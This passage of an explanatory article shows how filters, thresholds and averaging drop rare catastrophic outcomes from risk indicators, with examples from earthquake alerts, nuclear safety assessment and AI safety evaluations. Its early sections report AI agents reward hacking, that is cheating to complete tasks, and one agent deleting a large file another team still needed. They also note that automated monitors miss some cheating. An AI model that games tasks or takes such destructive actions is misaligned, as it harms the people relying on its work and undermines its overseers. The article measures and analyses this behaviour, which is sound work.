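# How aggregation filters remove rare catastrophic outcomes from risk indicators

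## What a risk indicator is and where outcomes can drop out of it

A risk indicator is a published number, grade or chart that summarises how much harm may occur. Regulators, emergency services, forecasting platforms and AI developers rely on them because nobody can act on thousands of separate readings, forecasts or test results. In a review of composite indicators, Saisana and Tarantola (2002) write that the builders of an indicator often have to give up some scientific accuracy because better data would cost too much.

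The compromise works badly for tail outcomes, which are very unlikely and far more harmful than the typical outcome. They make up a tiny share of the items in a dataset but sometimes account for most of the harm. Dropping a few odd items can therefore remove most of the recorded harm while leaving the dataset looking almost unchanged. A filter here is any step between the raw data and the indicator that drops, caps or down-weights items.

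Forecasting platforms publish aggregate forecasts, each a single probability computed from the forecasts of several people or models. Metaculus, one such platform, also groups questions into indexes. Its U.S. Democracy Threat Index covers 40 questions, its AI Diffusion Index covers 21, and an index on the world's readiness for artificial general intelligence in 2030 covers 8.

One hazard dashboard is PAGER, the US Geological Survey's automated earthquake alert system. It estimates deaths and economic losses, generally within 30 minutes of a significant earthquake, and converts each estimate into a colour. According to the USGS fact sheet *PAGER* (2010), yellow begins at one estimated death or $1 million of damage, orange at 100 deaths or $100 million, and red at 1,000 deaths or $1 billion. The higher of the two colours becomes the alert. On this scale, the Chilean earthquake of February 2010,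 which killed 486 people, rates orange for deaths and red for losses, so its overall alert is red.

A safety evaluation tests how often an AI model behaves harmfully or could enable harm. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such evaluations, covers 17 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in 78 reports, one per model. Its score for "reward hacking", in which an AI agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes a run in which an agent told to free space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. Such a run adds no more to the score than a trivial shortcut in the same scenario would.

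### Probability, expected harm and omitted risk

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) breaks a risk into three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answers form a list in which each line gives a scenario's description, its probability *p* and a measure of its damage *x*. The *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018) still includes this triplet among its examples of risk descriptions.

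Probability here means a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Kaplan and Garrick distinguish it from frequency, which comes from repeated trials. If 100 of 10,000 runs fail, the frequency of failure is 1%. Concluding that the next run has a 1% chance of failing requires assuming that it resembles the earlier ones. Forecasters also use odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, or *p*/(1 − *p*). A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4, and 0.01% to odds of 1 to 9,999.

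Expected harm is the sum of each scenario's probability times its harm:

expected harm = *p*₁*x*₁ + *p*₂*x*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*x*ₙ

Kaplan and Garrick find "probability times consequence" misleading as a definition of risk because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They prefer a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much. Mamuji and Etkin (2019), in *Disaster Risk Analysis Part 2*, illustrate the problem with a community that faces two risks. One destroys 1% of its assets every year. The other destroys all of them once a century on average, so the average annual loss is the same. The community can sustain the yearly loss indefinitely but may never recover from the total loss. Aven and colleagues consider expected values informative only for large populations and for individual risk.

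These objections are sound, and they make expected harm a lenient measure for judging filters. Expected harm gives a catastrophe no extra weight for being irreversible, so a filter that removes the worst outcomes, and most of the expected harm with them, would look even worse on a measure that included that weight. Expected harms can also be added together. A filter's omitted risk is the total expected harm of everything it has removed, and one can compare that total directly with what remains. Mamuji and Etkin concluded in earlier work that excluding rare events can lead to serious underestimates of the cumulative risk from all possible events.

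### From raw data to published figure

The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* covers the construction of an index from defining the concept to drawing the chart. Six operations affect whether tail outcomes stay in an indicator: choosing what is eligible, collecting data, checking their validity, capping extreme values, combining what remains, and displaying the result. Not every indicator goes through all six, and the order varies.

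Eligibility rules decide which hazards an indicator covers before any data enter it. USGS leaves landslides, liquefaction (soil that behaves like a liquid when shaken) and tsunamis out of its loss estimates, so a tsunami that kills more people than the shaking does not affect the alert colour, although the alert page links to tsunami warnings when a tsunami is likely. Analysts in other fields set a screening threshold and leave out hazards whose frequency or importance falls below it. The European Commission advises builders of indexes to aim for data coverage of at least 65% for each indicator and each country, which makes it harder to include a hazard that few countries have measured. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter rule for AI developers, who should exclude a known risk only where scientists agree that it is negligible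 or unlikely to apply to the model, and should document the decision. Rules like these cannot cover scenarios that nobody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick addressed this by adding a category called "other" to the list of scenarios, with its own probability, so that analysts have to estimate the probability of what they may have missed.

Data collection then misses any outcome that did not happen during the collection period or that nobody observed. The website behind Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers reports of misbehaving AI agents from public posts, so it omits incidents that nobody posted about.

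The same project also has a quality gate, which is a test that data, a test run or a forecaster must pass to be counted. A language model labels each report, and the public figures include only labels with a confidence of at least 0.9. That leaves 3,607 incidents, 121 of them (3.4%) severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. A severe incident described in a vaguely worded post could easily score below 0.9 and be excluded along with irrelevant reports. Such gates can miss cases even in controlled tests. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses an automated monitor to find cheating by AI agents and treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some instances. The US standards institute NIST had people confirm each case of successful cheating that it reported, and still warns of missed cases.

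Values that pass may still be too large for the scale. Clipping replaces every value beyond a limit with that limit. Winsorising, which the European Commission suggests as one way to treat outliers, is similar but replaces the extreme value with the next highest value in the data.

Combining values usually means taking some kind of average. The mean is the sum of the values divided by their number, and the median is the middle value in sorted order. Percentiles extend the idea of the median, and the 99th percentile is the smallest value with at least 99% of the data at or below it. NIST presents the mean, the median and the mode (the most frequent value) as three ways to define a typical value, and a tail outcome is by definition untypical. A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of values from the ends and averages the rest. JMP's *Alpha-Trimmed Mean* gives the example of five basketball players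 with heights of 63, 69, 72, 73 and 84 inches. The 20% trimmed mean excludes the shortest and tallest players and is 71.33 inches, compared with an ordinary mean of 72.2. Some spreadsheet programs remove the stated percentage in total and others remove it from each end, so two analysts can both trim "by 1%" and discard different amounts.

Even when a figure includes tail outcomes, the way it is displayed can hide them. Red on the earthquake scale covers every estimate of 1,000 deaths or more, so the colour doesn't distinguish 1,000 deaths from 100,000. The colour is also based on the most likely range of losses. A smaller chance of much greater losses appears only in the histogram next to it, which USGS includes so that users can judge how uncertain the alert level is.

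### Ten thousand test runs

Suppose a laboratory tests an AI agent 10,000 times and measures the harm of each run in the same unit. The agent does no harm in 9,900 runs, 1 unit of harm in each of 99 runs, and 100,000 units in the remaining run. The total is 100,099 units and the mean is just over 10 units per run, with the worst run contributing 99.9% of both.

| Treatment of the data | Mean harm per run | Share of runs with harm | Omitted risk per run |
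|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0099 | 1.00% | 0 |
| Reject the worst run as invalid | 0.0099 | 0.99% | 10.0000 |
| Cap harm at 10 | 0.0109 | 1.00% | 9.9990 |
| Winsorise the worst run (100,000 becomes 1) | 0.0100 | 1.00% | 9.9999 |
| Trim the worst 1% of runs | 0 | 0% | 10.0099 |

Rejection leaves 99 units of harm spread over 9,999 runs. The cap leaves 99 + 10 = 109 units over 10,000 runs. Trimming discards the 100 worst runs, which are all the runs with any harm. Each treatment changes or discards at most 1% of the data but removes more than 99.8% of the expected harm.

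The failure rate, meaning the share of runs with any harm, is hardly affected by the worst run. It falls from 1.00% to 0.99% when the laboratory rejects that run, and it would still have been 1.00% before the rejection if the run had done 1 unit of harm instead of 100,000. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) found in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that 79% of 210 AI safety benchmarks relied mainly or only on pass-or-fail proportions of this kind. Percentiles do little better. The median and the 99th percentile are both 0, and even the 99.99th percentile is only 1.

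The unfiltered mean of about 10 also describes the agent poorly, because no run did between 1 and 100,000 units of harm. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) explains that, for AI agents that mostly act safely, average harm is roughly the probability of the rare failure times the harm it does, so the average can be small even when the failure is extreme. If the worst run had done 1,000 units of harm, the mean would have been 0.11, which few readers would find alarming.

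### Why filters exist

Now suppose that the 100,000 was a logging error. Then 0.0099 is correct, the unfiltered mean is about a thousand times too high, and the laboratory was right to reject the run. MathWorks' *Measures of Central Tendency* warns that outliers, data entry errors and glitches exist in almost all real data, and that one bad value can pull the mean far off. Nobody can tell from the number alone whether a reading is a glitch or a catastrophe, so somebody has to look at the run.

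Noise is a reason to filter even when every reading is correct. If the true chance of the disastrous failure is 1 in 10,000 per run, a batch of 10,000 runs has a 37% chance of containing no such failure and an 18% chance of containing two. The mean would be about 0.01 with no failures and about 20 with two, even though the agent hadn't changed. A developer who wants to know whether a new version handles everyday tasks better than the old one therefore has good reason to trim, but it would be a mistake to publish the trimmed figure as a measure of risk.

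Extreme values also distort scales that set the lowest value at 0 and the highest at 100, a common way to make different quantities comparable. With the worst run included, each of the 99 minor harms scores 0.001, and the chart shows one spike and a flat line. The European Commission wants to keep outliers from becoming "unintended benchmarks" in this way. It suggests considering treatment of outliers where skewness (how lopsided the data are) exceeds 2 and kurtosis (how much extreme values dominate the spread) exceeds 3.5. The 10,000 runs have a skewness of about 100 and a kurtosis of about 10,000, so they clearly meet this rule of thumb for treatment, even though their extreme value is a real catastrophe.

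Manipulation matters most where people supply the numbers. If nine forecasters put the probability of an event at 1% and a tenth enters 90% to get a headline, the mean rises to 9.9% while the median stays at 1%. But the median would also stay at 1% if the tenth forecaster entered 90% because they alone had relevant knowledge.

Finally, there are limits to how much information readers can take in and how much an organisation can check. USGS reports over 30,000 earthquakes a year, of which about 25 cause significant damage, injuries or deaths. Between September 2010 and December 2025, USGS generated 10,513 alerts from its loss estimates, of which 10,063 were green and 45 were red. Emergency officials need the red alerts quickly, and USGS argues that waiting for highly accurate loss estimates may delay the response and increase the loss.

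### When a filter overstates a tail outcome

Filters can also overstate risk, depending on what they remove. If the laboratory throws out 5,000 of the harmless runs because the agent never got started, the mean doubles to 20 and the failure rate to 2%. Those figures are right for tasks that the agent attempts, but double the correct figures for a service in which half of all requests stall. Limits on the values a form accepts can also inflate an estimate. A form that accepts no probability below 1% turns a one-in-a-million forecast into one in a hundred. In the collection of agent incidents, 3.4% of cases are severe, but the collection includes only what users chose to report. People have little reason to post about a session in which nothing went wrong, so the chance of severe harm in an ordinary session must be far lower.

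## Screening out hazards whose frequency falls below a cut-off

Nuclear engineers use two numerical cut-offs when they calculate how likely a reactor accident is. A screening threshold removes whole hazards, such as meteorites or solar flares, before anyone models them in detail. A truncation limit then removes unlikely combinations of equipment failures from the calculation. Engineers have published enough about both to show how much each leaves out.

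### How analysts calculate a core damage frequency

A probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often a nuclear plant would have a serious accident and which failures would cause it. Level 1 ends at damage to the reactor core, Level 2 continues to the release of radioactive material, and Level 3 to the effects on people. The main result of Level 1 is the core damage frequency, the expected number of core damage accidents per reactor per year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives its current recommendations for Level 1 in *Development and Application of Level 1 Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2024).

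Analysts start from an initiating event, such as a loss of grid power. According to the IAEA's *Risk Aggregation for Nuclear Installations* (2021), an initiating event either could damage the core directly or disrupts normal operation so that other systems have to prevent damage. An event tree then branches according to whether each safety system works, and a fault tree traces a system's failure back to component failures and human errors. In a fault tree, an AND gate joins failures that must all happen, and an OR gate joins failures when any one of them is enough.

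Suppose a plant loses grid power once in 100 years on average. It then needs cooling water, which either of two pumps can supply through a single valve. Cooling fails if both pumps fail or if the valve fails. Any set of failures that causes the accident is a cut set, and a minimal cut set contains no failure that the accident could do without. The two pumps form one minimal cut set and the valve forms another. The valve and one pump together are a cut set but not a minimal one, since the valve is enough on its own. If each pump fails 1% of the time, independently of the other, and the valve fails 0.002% of the time, the yearly frequencies are:

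both pumps: 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶

valve: 0.01 × 0.00002 = 2 × 10⁻⁷

The core damage frequency is their sum, 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ a year, or about once in 830,000 years.

This sum is slightly too high because it counts twice the cases in which the pumps and the valve all fail. Zhu (2004) still uses it throughout *Criteria for Assessing the Quality of Nuclear Probabilistic Risk Assessments* because it is quick to compute and accurate enough for most purposes. The sum is less accurate for strong earthquakes, which damage many components at once. Bäckström, Krcal and Wang (2026), in *Minimal Cut Set List Quantification with Mutually Exclusive Events and High Probabilities*, describe cases in which the probability of core damage after the earthquake may be 0.8 or higher. The overlaps between cut sets are then too large to ignore, and the software needs a more exact method. Assuming that components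 fail independently can cause a much larger error, making the estimate too low. If the second pump failed in one out of ten cases where the first had failed, perhaps because both had the same manufacturing defect, the frequency for the pumps would rise tenfold to 10⁻⁵.

### Truncating small cut sets

A full plant model has more minimal cut sets than a computer can list, so the software discards those whose probability or frequency is below the truncation limit. In the example, a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷ would discard the valve, the only component that could cause the accident by itself, and with it a sixth of the core damage frequency. Aviation rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is, but a truncation limit applies the same threshold to single failures as to combinations of failures.

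Truncation often introduces very little error. In *Evaluation of Truncation Error in Minimal Cut Set-Based Fault Tree Analysis* (2005), Choi and Cho tested five truncation limits on a fault tree with 677 basic events, the individual failures at the bottom of the tree.

| Truncation limit | Minimal cut sets kept | Calculated probability of system failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 230 | 2.4164 × 10⁻⁴ |
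| 10⁻¹⁰ | 2,245 | 2.4407 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻¹² | 12,201 | 2.4420 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻¹⁴ | 51,321 | 2.4420 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 103,170 | 2.4420 × 10⁻⁴ |

With a limit of 10⁻⁸, the software kept 0.2% of the cut sets it found with the lowest limit, but these accounted for 99% of the probability. The 102,940 cut sets it discarded had a total probability of about 2.6 × 10⁻⁶. Nobody could have known from the limit alone that the total was so small, because that many cut sets, each just below 10⁻⁸, could have added up to about 10⁻³, four times the probability of failure from all causes.

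Analysts therefore need to estimate how much risk the cut-off has removed. Modarres and Dezfuli (1984), in *A Truncation Methodology for Evaluating Large Fault Trees*, criticised the usual practice of the time, in which analysts chose the limit subjectively and could not estimate the error. Their method limits both the size and the probability of cut sets and gives the largest error that can result. The more common check is to lower the limit and see whether the answer changes. Choi (2010) explains in *An Extrapolation Method for Estimating Truncation Errors in PSAs* that, under the American Society of Mechanical Engineers standard, analysts lower the limit by a factor of ten at a time until the changes in core damage frequency are shrinking and the last one is below 5%.

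A last change of less than 5% doesn't guarantee that less than 5% is missing. If each step adds a fraction *r* of what the step before it added, then after a last change of size *d* all the remaining steps together would add

*d* × *r* / (1 − *r*)

Choi estimates what truncation has removed by fitting curves to series of such changes. In one of these curves, *r* is about 0.52, so the remaining steps would together add slightly more than the last one did.

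Choi applied the method to 11 assessments of Korean plants and found that truncation had removed less than 2% of the core damage frequency in nine of them. In the other two, it had removed 12.4% (Shin-Wolsong 1 and 2) and 13.0% (Shin-Kori 1 and 2). Analysts had used a limit of 10⁻¹¹ in both, but the same limit had removed only 1.8% and 1.0% in two other assessments. A limit that is strict enough for one plant model can evidently be too loose for another. Čepin (2005) concludes in *Analysis of truncation limit in probabilistic safety assessment* that models with more basic events need stricter limits than the guidance of the time recommended.

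Čepin also considers importance measures, which show how much each component matters to the total. One of these, the risk achievement worth, is the factor by which the probability of system failure would rise if a given component were certain to fail. In Choi and Cho's fault tree, a limit of 10⁻⁸ removed only about 1% of the total probability but lowered this factor from 11.1 to 8.5 for one component. That component rarely fails, so the cut sets containing it are improbable and truncation removes many of them. Such errors can affect decisions because, according to Čepin, a proposed equipment change may look acceptable under a loose limit and unacceptable under a stricter one.

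The convergence check also treats the model's failure probabilities as known, although analysts are often unsure of them. Zhu examined this for the cooling-water system of a pressurised-water reactor. With a single best estimate for each input, every truncation limit between 10⁻⁸ and 5 × 10⁻⁷ removed the same 0.93% of the core damage frequency. When Zhu repeated the calculation 5,000 times with inputs drawn from their uncertainty ranges, the average share removed ranged from 0.97% to 59%, depending on the limit. An important cut set may be just above the limit at its best estimate but fall below it in many of the draws. Zhu chose a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁸, which kept the share removed below 5% in about 95% of the draws.

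### Screening solar flares and meteorites

Analysts can rerun a truncated model with a lower limit, but a hazard they have screened out never enters the model. Fiely, Gaussa and colleagues (2026), who work for the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse, explained in *Screening of Other External Hazards* that the screening rules have become a practical problem for makers of new reactors. They presented the paper in July 2026 at PSAM 18, a conference on probabilistic safety assessment.

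Analysts of older plants typically leave out an external hazard if it contributes less than 10⁻⁶ a year to the core damage frequency. Fiely and colleagues trace this threshold to US regulatory guidance, which limits total risk to 10⁻⁴ a year; the threshold is 1% of that limit. The guidance also requires a lower threshold for plants with a lower baseline risk. For a new design whose core damage frequency from internal events (equipment failures and human errors inside the plant) is around 10⁻⁶ a year, the threshold becomes about 10⁻⁸. The core damage frequency of Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor is even lower, at 4 × 10⁻⁷ a year.

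Fiely and colleagues regard the extra work as an unintended consequence, because safer plants need a more detailed study of the same meteorite hazard. But the adjustment makes sense if the aim is an accurate total. A hazard contributing 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year would be 0.5% of the risk of an older plant with a total of 10⁻⁴, while at an AP1000 it would exceed the risk from all internal events combined.

Solar flares illustrate how much analysis the lower threshold can require. Small flares reach Earth regularly but have almost no effect, so analysts screen them out. Flares stronger than the one of March 1989 could cut a plant off from the grid. They occur about 0.0196 times a year, and the probability of core damage after such a loss of power is about 10⁻⁶ or less, so they contribute up to about 2 × 10⁻⁸ a year to the core damage frequency. Flares larger than any on record might also disable the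 plant's instruments and controls. Nobody has observed one in 400 years, and a standard estimate for events that have not occurred, half an event divided by the observation period, gives 0.5/400 = 0.00125 a year. Multiplying this by the same 10⁻⁶ gives a contribution of 1.25 × 10⁻⁹ a year.

Together, the two groups contribute about 2.1 × 10⁻⁸, which is negligible under the old threshold but twice the new one. The estimate for the largest flares is the less certain of the two. Fiely and colleagues consider it conservative, but they use the same probability of core damage, 10⁻⁶, whether or not the flare disables the controls. If losing the controls made core damage ten times more likely, the largest flares alone would exceed the threshold.

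For meteorites, Fiely and colleagues begin with a formula for how many objects more than *L* kilometres across hit the Earth each year:

frequency = 1.8368 × 10⁻⁶ × *L*^(−2.354)

They then use a simulator to find how far from the impact the blast would produce winds of 100 mph, which they conservatively take as enough to damage the plant. Finally, they multiply the frequency by the share of the Earth's surface that lies within this distance. Objects 25 to 50 metres across arrive 0.00873 times a year and have a damage radius of 24 km, which gives

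0.00873 × (π × 24²) / 510,000,000 = 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ a year

The calculation covers 17 size bands, of which these are six:

| Diameter (metres) | Impacts anywhere on Earth per year | Damage radius (km) | Impacts damaging the plant per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 10 | 1.50 | 1 | 9.25 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10 to 25 | 0.0829 | 1 | 5.11 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 25 to 50 | 0.00873 | 24 | 3.10 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 50 to 75 | 0.00130 | 22 | 3.89 × 10⁻⁹ |
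| 100 to 200 | 3.34 × 10⁻⁴ | 50 | 5.14 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Over 1,500 | 7.07 × 10⁻⁷ | 1,350 | 7.94 × 10⁻⁹ |

The stated total for all 17 bands is 6.15 × 10⁻⁸ a year, about six times the threshold of 10⁻⁸, so meteorites stay in the assessment until a more detailed study lowers the figure. But 16 of the bands are each below the threshold, and together they make up about half of the total. If Fiely and colleagues had compared each band with the threshold separately, only the objects between 25 and 50 metres would have remained.

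### Impacts that would devastate the world

The last row of the table understates the danger, as Fiely and colleagues acknowledge in a note. They assume that an object more than 1.5 km across endangers the plant only if it lands within 1,350 km, although an impact of that size would have effects worldwide. If every impact of that size led to core damage, the contribution would be 7.07 × 10⁻⁷ a year, which is 89 times the figure in the table and more than the AP1000's risk from all internal events.

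They propose leaving these impacts out instead of using the higher figure. No realistic design change would protect the reactor from them, so studying them more closely would not help anyone design a better plant. The reactor accident would also add little to the harm the impact had already done. This is a good argument for leaving them out of a plant assessment. The AP1000's total core damage frequency is 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ a year, mostly from fire and earthquakes. Including global impacts at full frequency would make them about a quarter of the new total, and would make fire and earthquakes, which engineers can do something about, look less important than they are.

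Fiely and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that further study is of little use where an event would destroy the plant regardless of its design, because the event would probably devastate the surrounding area as well. This may be true near a volcano. They put the frequency of a super-eruption at Yellowstone at about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ a year, which exceeds even the threshold for older plants, and suggest that a plant within 60 miles could still screen it out. But the smallest meteorites in their table have a damage radius of only 1 km. One that hit the reactor would leave nearby towns standing, and radioactive material could reach their residents.

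These proposals remove events because they are so harmful, whatever their frequency. The result is fine if used only to guide plant design, but it would be a serious mistake to reuse it as a general measure of how much harm may occur. Suppose an impact by an object more than 1.5 km across killed one billion people. At 7.07 × 10⁻⁷ a year, its expected harm would be about 700 deaths a year worldwide. If every core damage accident killed 10,000 people, the expected harm from 400 plants with the AP1000's core damage frequency would total about 9 deaths a year. A risk indicator that added up the plant assessments would omit almost 99% of the combined expected harm from impacts and reactor accidents.

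Such an indicator would have to include the impact once, for the whole world, because including it at each of 400 plants would count one catastrophe 400 times. Similarly, the IAEA warns that measures for a single reactor may not be enough to describe the risk of a whole site, where one earthquake can damage several reactors and the pools that store used fuel.

### The partition problem

The meteorite bands are an example of a general weakness. Suppose that analysts divide a danger into *n* hazards whose frequencies add up to its total frequency, then drop every hazard whose frequency is below a threshold *t*. Each omitted hazard contributes less than *t*, but together they can contribute almost *nt*. If *t* is 1% of a plant's baseline risk, 100 hazards just below the threshold would add almost as much risk as the baseline.

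The result also depends on how analysts draw the boundaries. A hazard whose total frequency *F* is at least *t* stays in the assessment if they treat it as one hazard, but drops out entirely if they divide it into *n* parts of equal frequency, with *n* larger than *F*/*t*, because each part's frequency, *F*/*n*, is then less than *t*. For meteorites, splitting the band from 25 to 50 metres into four parts of equal frequency would give each part about 7.75 × 10⁻⁹ a year. All 20 bands would then be below 10⁻⁸, although the total frequency of meteorite strikes on the plant would be unchanged.

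The boundaries between hazards are rarely natural. Bäckström and colleagues describe earthquake hazard as a continuum that analysts divide into intervals to simplify their work. The same difficulty arises when analysts divide accidents by which sources of radiation are damaged. A site with two reactors and a fuel pool has seven possible combinations, from damage to one source alone to damage to all three, and a site with *n* sources has 2ⁿ − 1. Applying a cut-off to each combination separately could easily remove the rare accident that damages every source at once.

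Fiely and colleagues avoid the problem within each hazard by adding up the meteorite bands and the groups of flares before comparing them with the threshold. But meteorites, satellites, flares and volcanoes each still have their own threshold. They also propose setting the threshold at 1% of the combined risk from all hazards, or about 2 × 10⁻⁸ for the AP1000. This makes the threshold easier to pass, but it would still apply to one hazard at a time.

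If a screen omits *n* hazards whose frequencies fall below a threshold *t*, and the worst of them would do harm *x*ₘₐₓ, the omitted risk can approach *n* × *t* × *x*ₘₐₓ. A frequency threshold therefore gives no useful limit on omitted risk unless something also limits the harm. Core damage frequency partly avoids this problem by treating every core damage accident as the same outcome, but an indicator that covers both power cuts and pandemics cannot do so.

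### The case for ignoring very small probabilities

People ignore small probabilities every day, and some philosophers think they are right to. One of them, Martin Smith, would treat the risk of a fatal car accident as *de minimis*, a legal term for matters too trivial to consider. Another argument for ignoring small probabilities is that if people always choose the action with the highest expected value, a large enough prize can outweigh any realistic benefit, even when the chance of winning it is almost zero. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* calls this result fanaticism, and one common way to moderate it is to round very low probabilities down to zero.

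Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, reject all such thresholds. Their main objection is a version of the partition problem in which the analyst divides people instead of hazards. Suppose a new chemical gives each of 10 million people a one-in-a-million chance of dying, independently of the others. About ten will die, and the probability of at least one death is 99.995%. If 10,000 towns of 1,000 people each decide for themselves, every town has only a 0.1% chance of a death and may ignore the risk. Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that applying the threshold locally can mean ignoring a near-certain death. Applying it to the whole population over time requires more knowledge of other and future risks than any real decision-maker has.

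Other ways of defining the threshold also have problems. One approach is to ignore a risk if nobody could later establish whether it had caused harm. Lundgren and Stefánsson repeat the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's example of three substances that each raise the probability of death by half a percentage point. Doctors can identify the victims if the background risk is close to zero, but if it is already 10%, the extra deaths can't be distinguished from random variation, even though the substance kills just as many people.

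A further objection applies only to rules that ignore small risks completely. If two playground paints are identical except that one very slightly raises the risk of cancer in children with a rare condition, such a rule treats them as equally good, but the safer one is plainly better. A threshold that only lowers the priority of small risks avoids this objection, because a planner could still use those risks to break ties.

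Smith has proposed a threshold based on how abnormal an outcome would be instead of how improbable it is. Lundgren and Stefánsson present three arguments against this proposal in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* (2023). They reply to the risk researchers Aven and Seif, who had defended the principle as useful in practice, in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (2022).

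The objection about local and global thresholds is partly right for engineering. A company that assesses a nuclear plant has a finite list of known hazards and can estimate what the ones below the threshold add up to, as analysts already do for truncated cut sets. If that sum is small, leaving them out saves work and has little effect on the result. But Lundgren and Stefánsson are right that it isn't enough for each item to be small. The worry about fanaticism may justify ignoring an outcome whose total probability is minute, but dividing the danger from meteorites into more bands doesn't make the total danger any smaller.

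### When the calculation may be wrong

All these comparisons assume that analysts can tell whether a frequency really is below 10⁻⁸. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe, *A* the case in which the argument is sound and ¬*A* the case in which it is flawed. Then

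P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | ¬*A*) P(¬*A*)

where P(*X* | *A*) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose a report puts this at one in a billion. Suppose also that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it were. The result is

P(*X*) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

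The corrected figure is about a thousand times the reported one, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. If these were yearly frequencies for a hazard at a new reactor, the reported figure would be a tenth of the screening threshold and the corrected figure would be a hundred times the threshold.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite research estimating that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The mistake can be in the theory, the model that applies it or the arithmetic. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. The actual yield was 15 megatons, and the fallout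 killed a Japanese fisherman.

The safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in the United States, also had a flaw. Physicists had argued that collisions in nature were often more energetic and had not destroyed the Earth or the stars. An influential analysis along these lines put the probability of a disaster below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year of operation. The accelerator had run for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be alive to observe its destruction. Their corrected estimate was lower, below 10⁻¹² a year, so the flaw hadn't hidden a greater danger, but the experts who relied on the analysis had missed it.

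*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to a remark by the physicist Michelangelo Mangano about black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, in which he mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A calculated probability that small adds almost nothing to P(*X*), so the decision depends on how much one trusts the physics.

The weak point of the method is P(*X* | ¬*A*), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that this term is the hardest to estimate, and they assume a value for it in their example. For meteorites, observation limits how large it can be. A one-in-a-thousand chance that a faulty blast model had understated the frequency by a factor of 100 would raise the expected frequency by only about 10%. The correction matters much more for hazards with no record to check against, such as the largest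 solar flares or new physics.

Ord and colleagues answer several objections. A mistake could also mean that the true probability is lower, but it can be only very slightly lower than an estimate of one in a billion, while it could be far higher. The argument doesn't rule out harmless actions such as dropping a pencil, since not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. The argument also applies to their own paper, but even if their method had only a 10% chance of being right, the one-in-a-billion estimate would still rise to about one in ten million.

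A second argument that doesn't depend on the first reduces the extra risk. The first argument in a later safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider was that any black holes would quickly evaporate. The second was that if they did not, they would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, and natural collisions would already have produced dangerous ones. The third was that even stable, neutral black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or have already destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The analysis can fail only if all three arguments do, although a mistake in physics that they share could undermine them together.

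## Validity checks and scale limits that lose extreme readings

A hazard that passes screening can still drop out of an indicator during measurement. Analysts distrust readings far outside the usual range, and some instruments cannot record very large values correctly. Evaluators of AI models face both problems because they discard test runs that look invalid and grade the rest on scales with a maximum score.

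### How a validity check works

A validity check starts with a plausible range, which analysts usually set from past data. Software flags every reading outside the range. The analysts may then drop the flagged readings, hold them until another source confirms them, or keep them with a warning for users.

If real events put a share *r* of all readings outside the range and errors put a share *e* there, the probability that a flagged reading is real is

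*r* / (*r* + *e*)

Suppose an instrument takes 50 million readings a year. Errors push 1 in 10,000 readings below its range, and real events push 1 in a million below it. The software would flag 5,050 readings, of which 50 would be real. An analyst who dropped all the flagged readings would be right about 99% of them but would remove every real extreme from the data.

Where and when the flags occur can help identify their cause. Random errors would produce about 14 flags a day, scattered across the globe, so two thousand flags from one region in one month would need another explanation, such as a broken instrument or a real change.

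### The Antarctic ozone hole

By October 1983 the ozone layer over Antarctica had thinned dramatically. In the popular account of the discovery, recounted in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (IMS Bulletin, 1990), NASA had the low readings first, but its software suppressed them. NASA supposedly found them only when it re-examined its data after British and Japanese scientists had published theirs.

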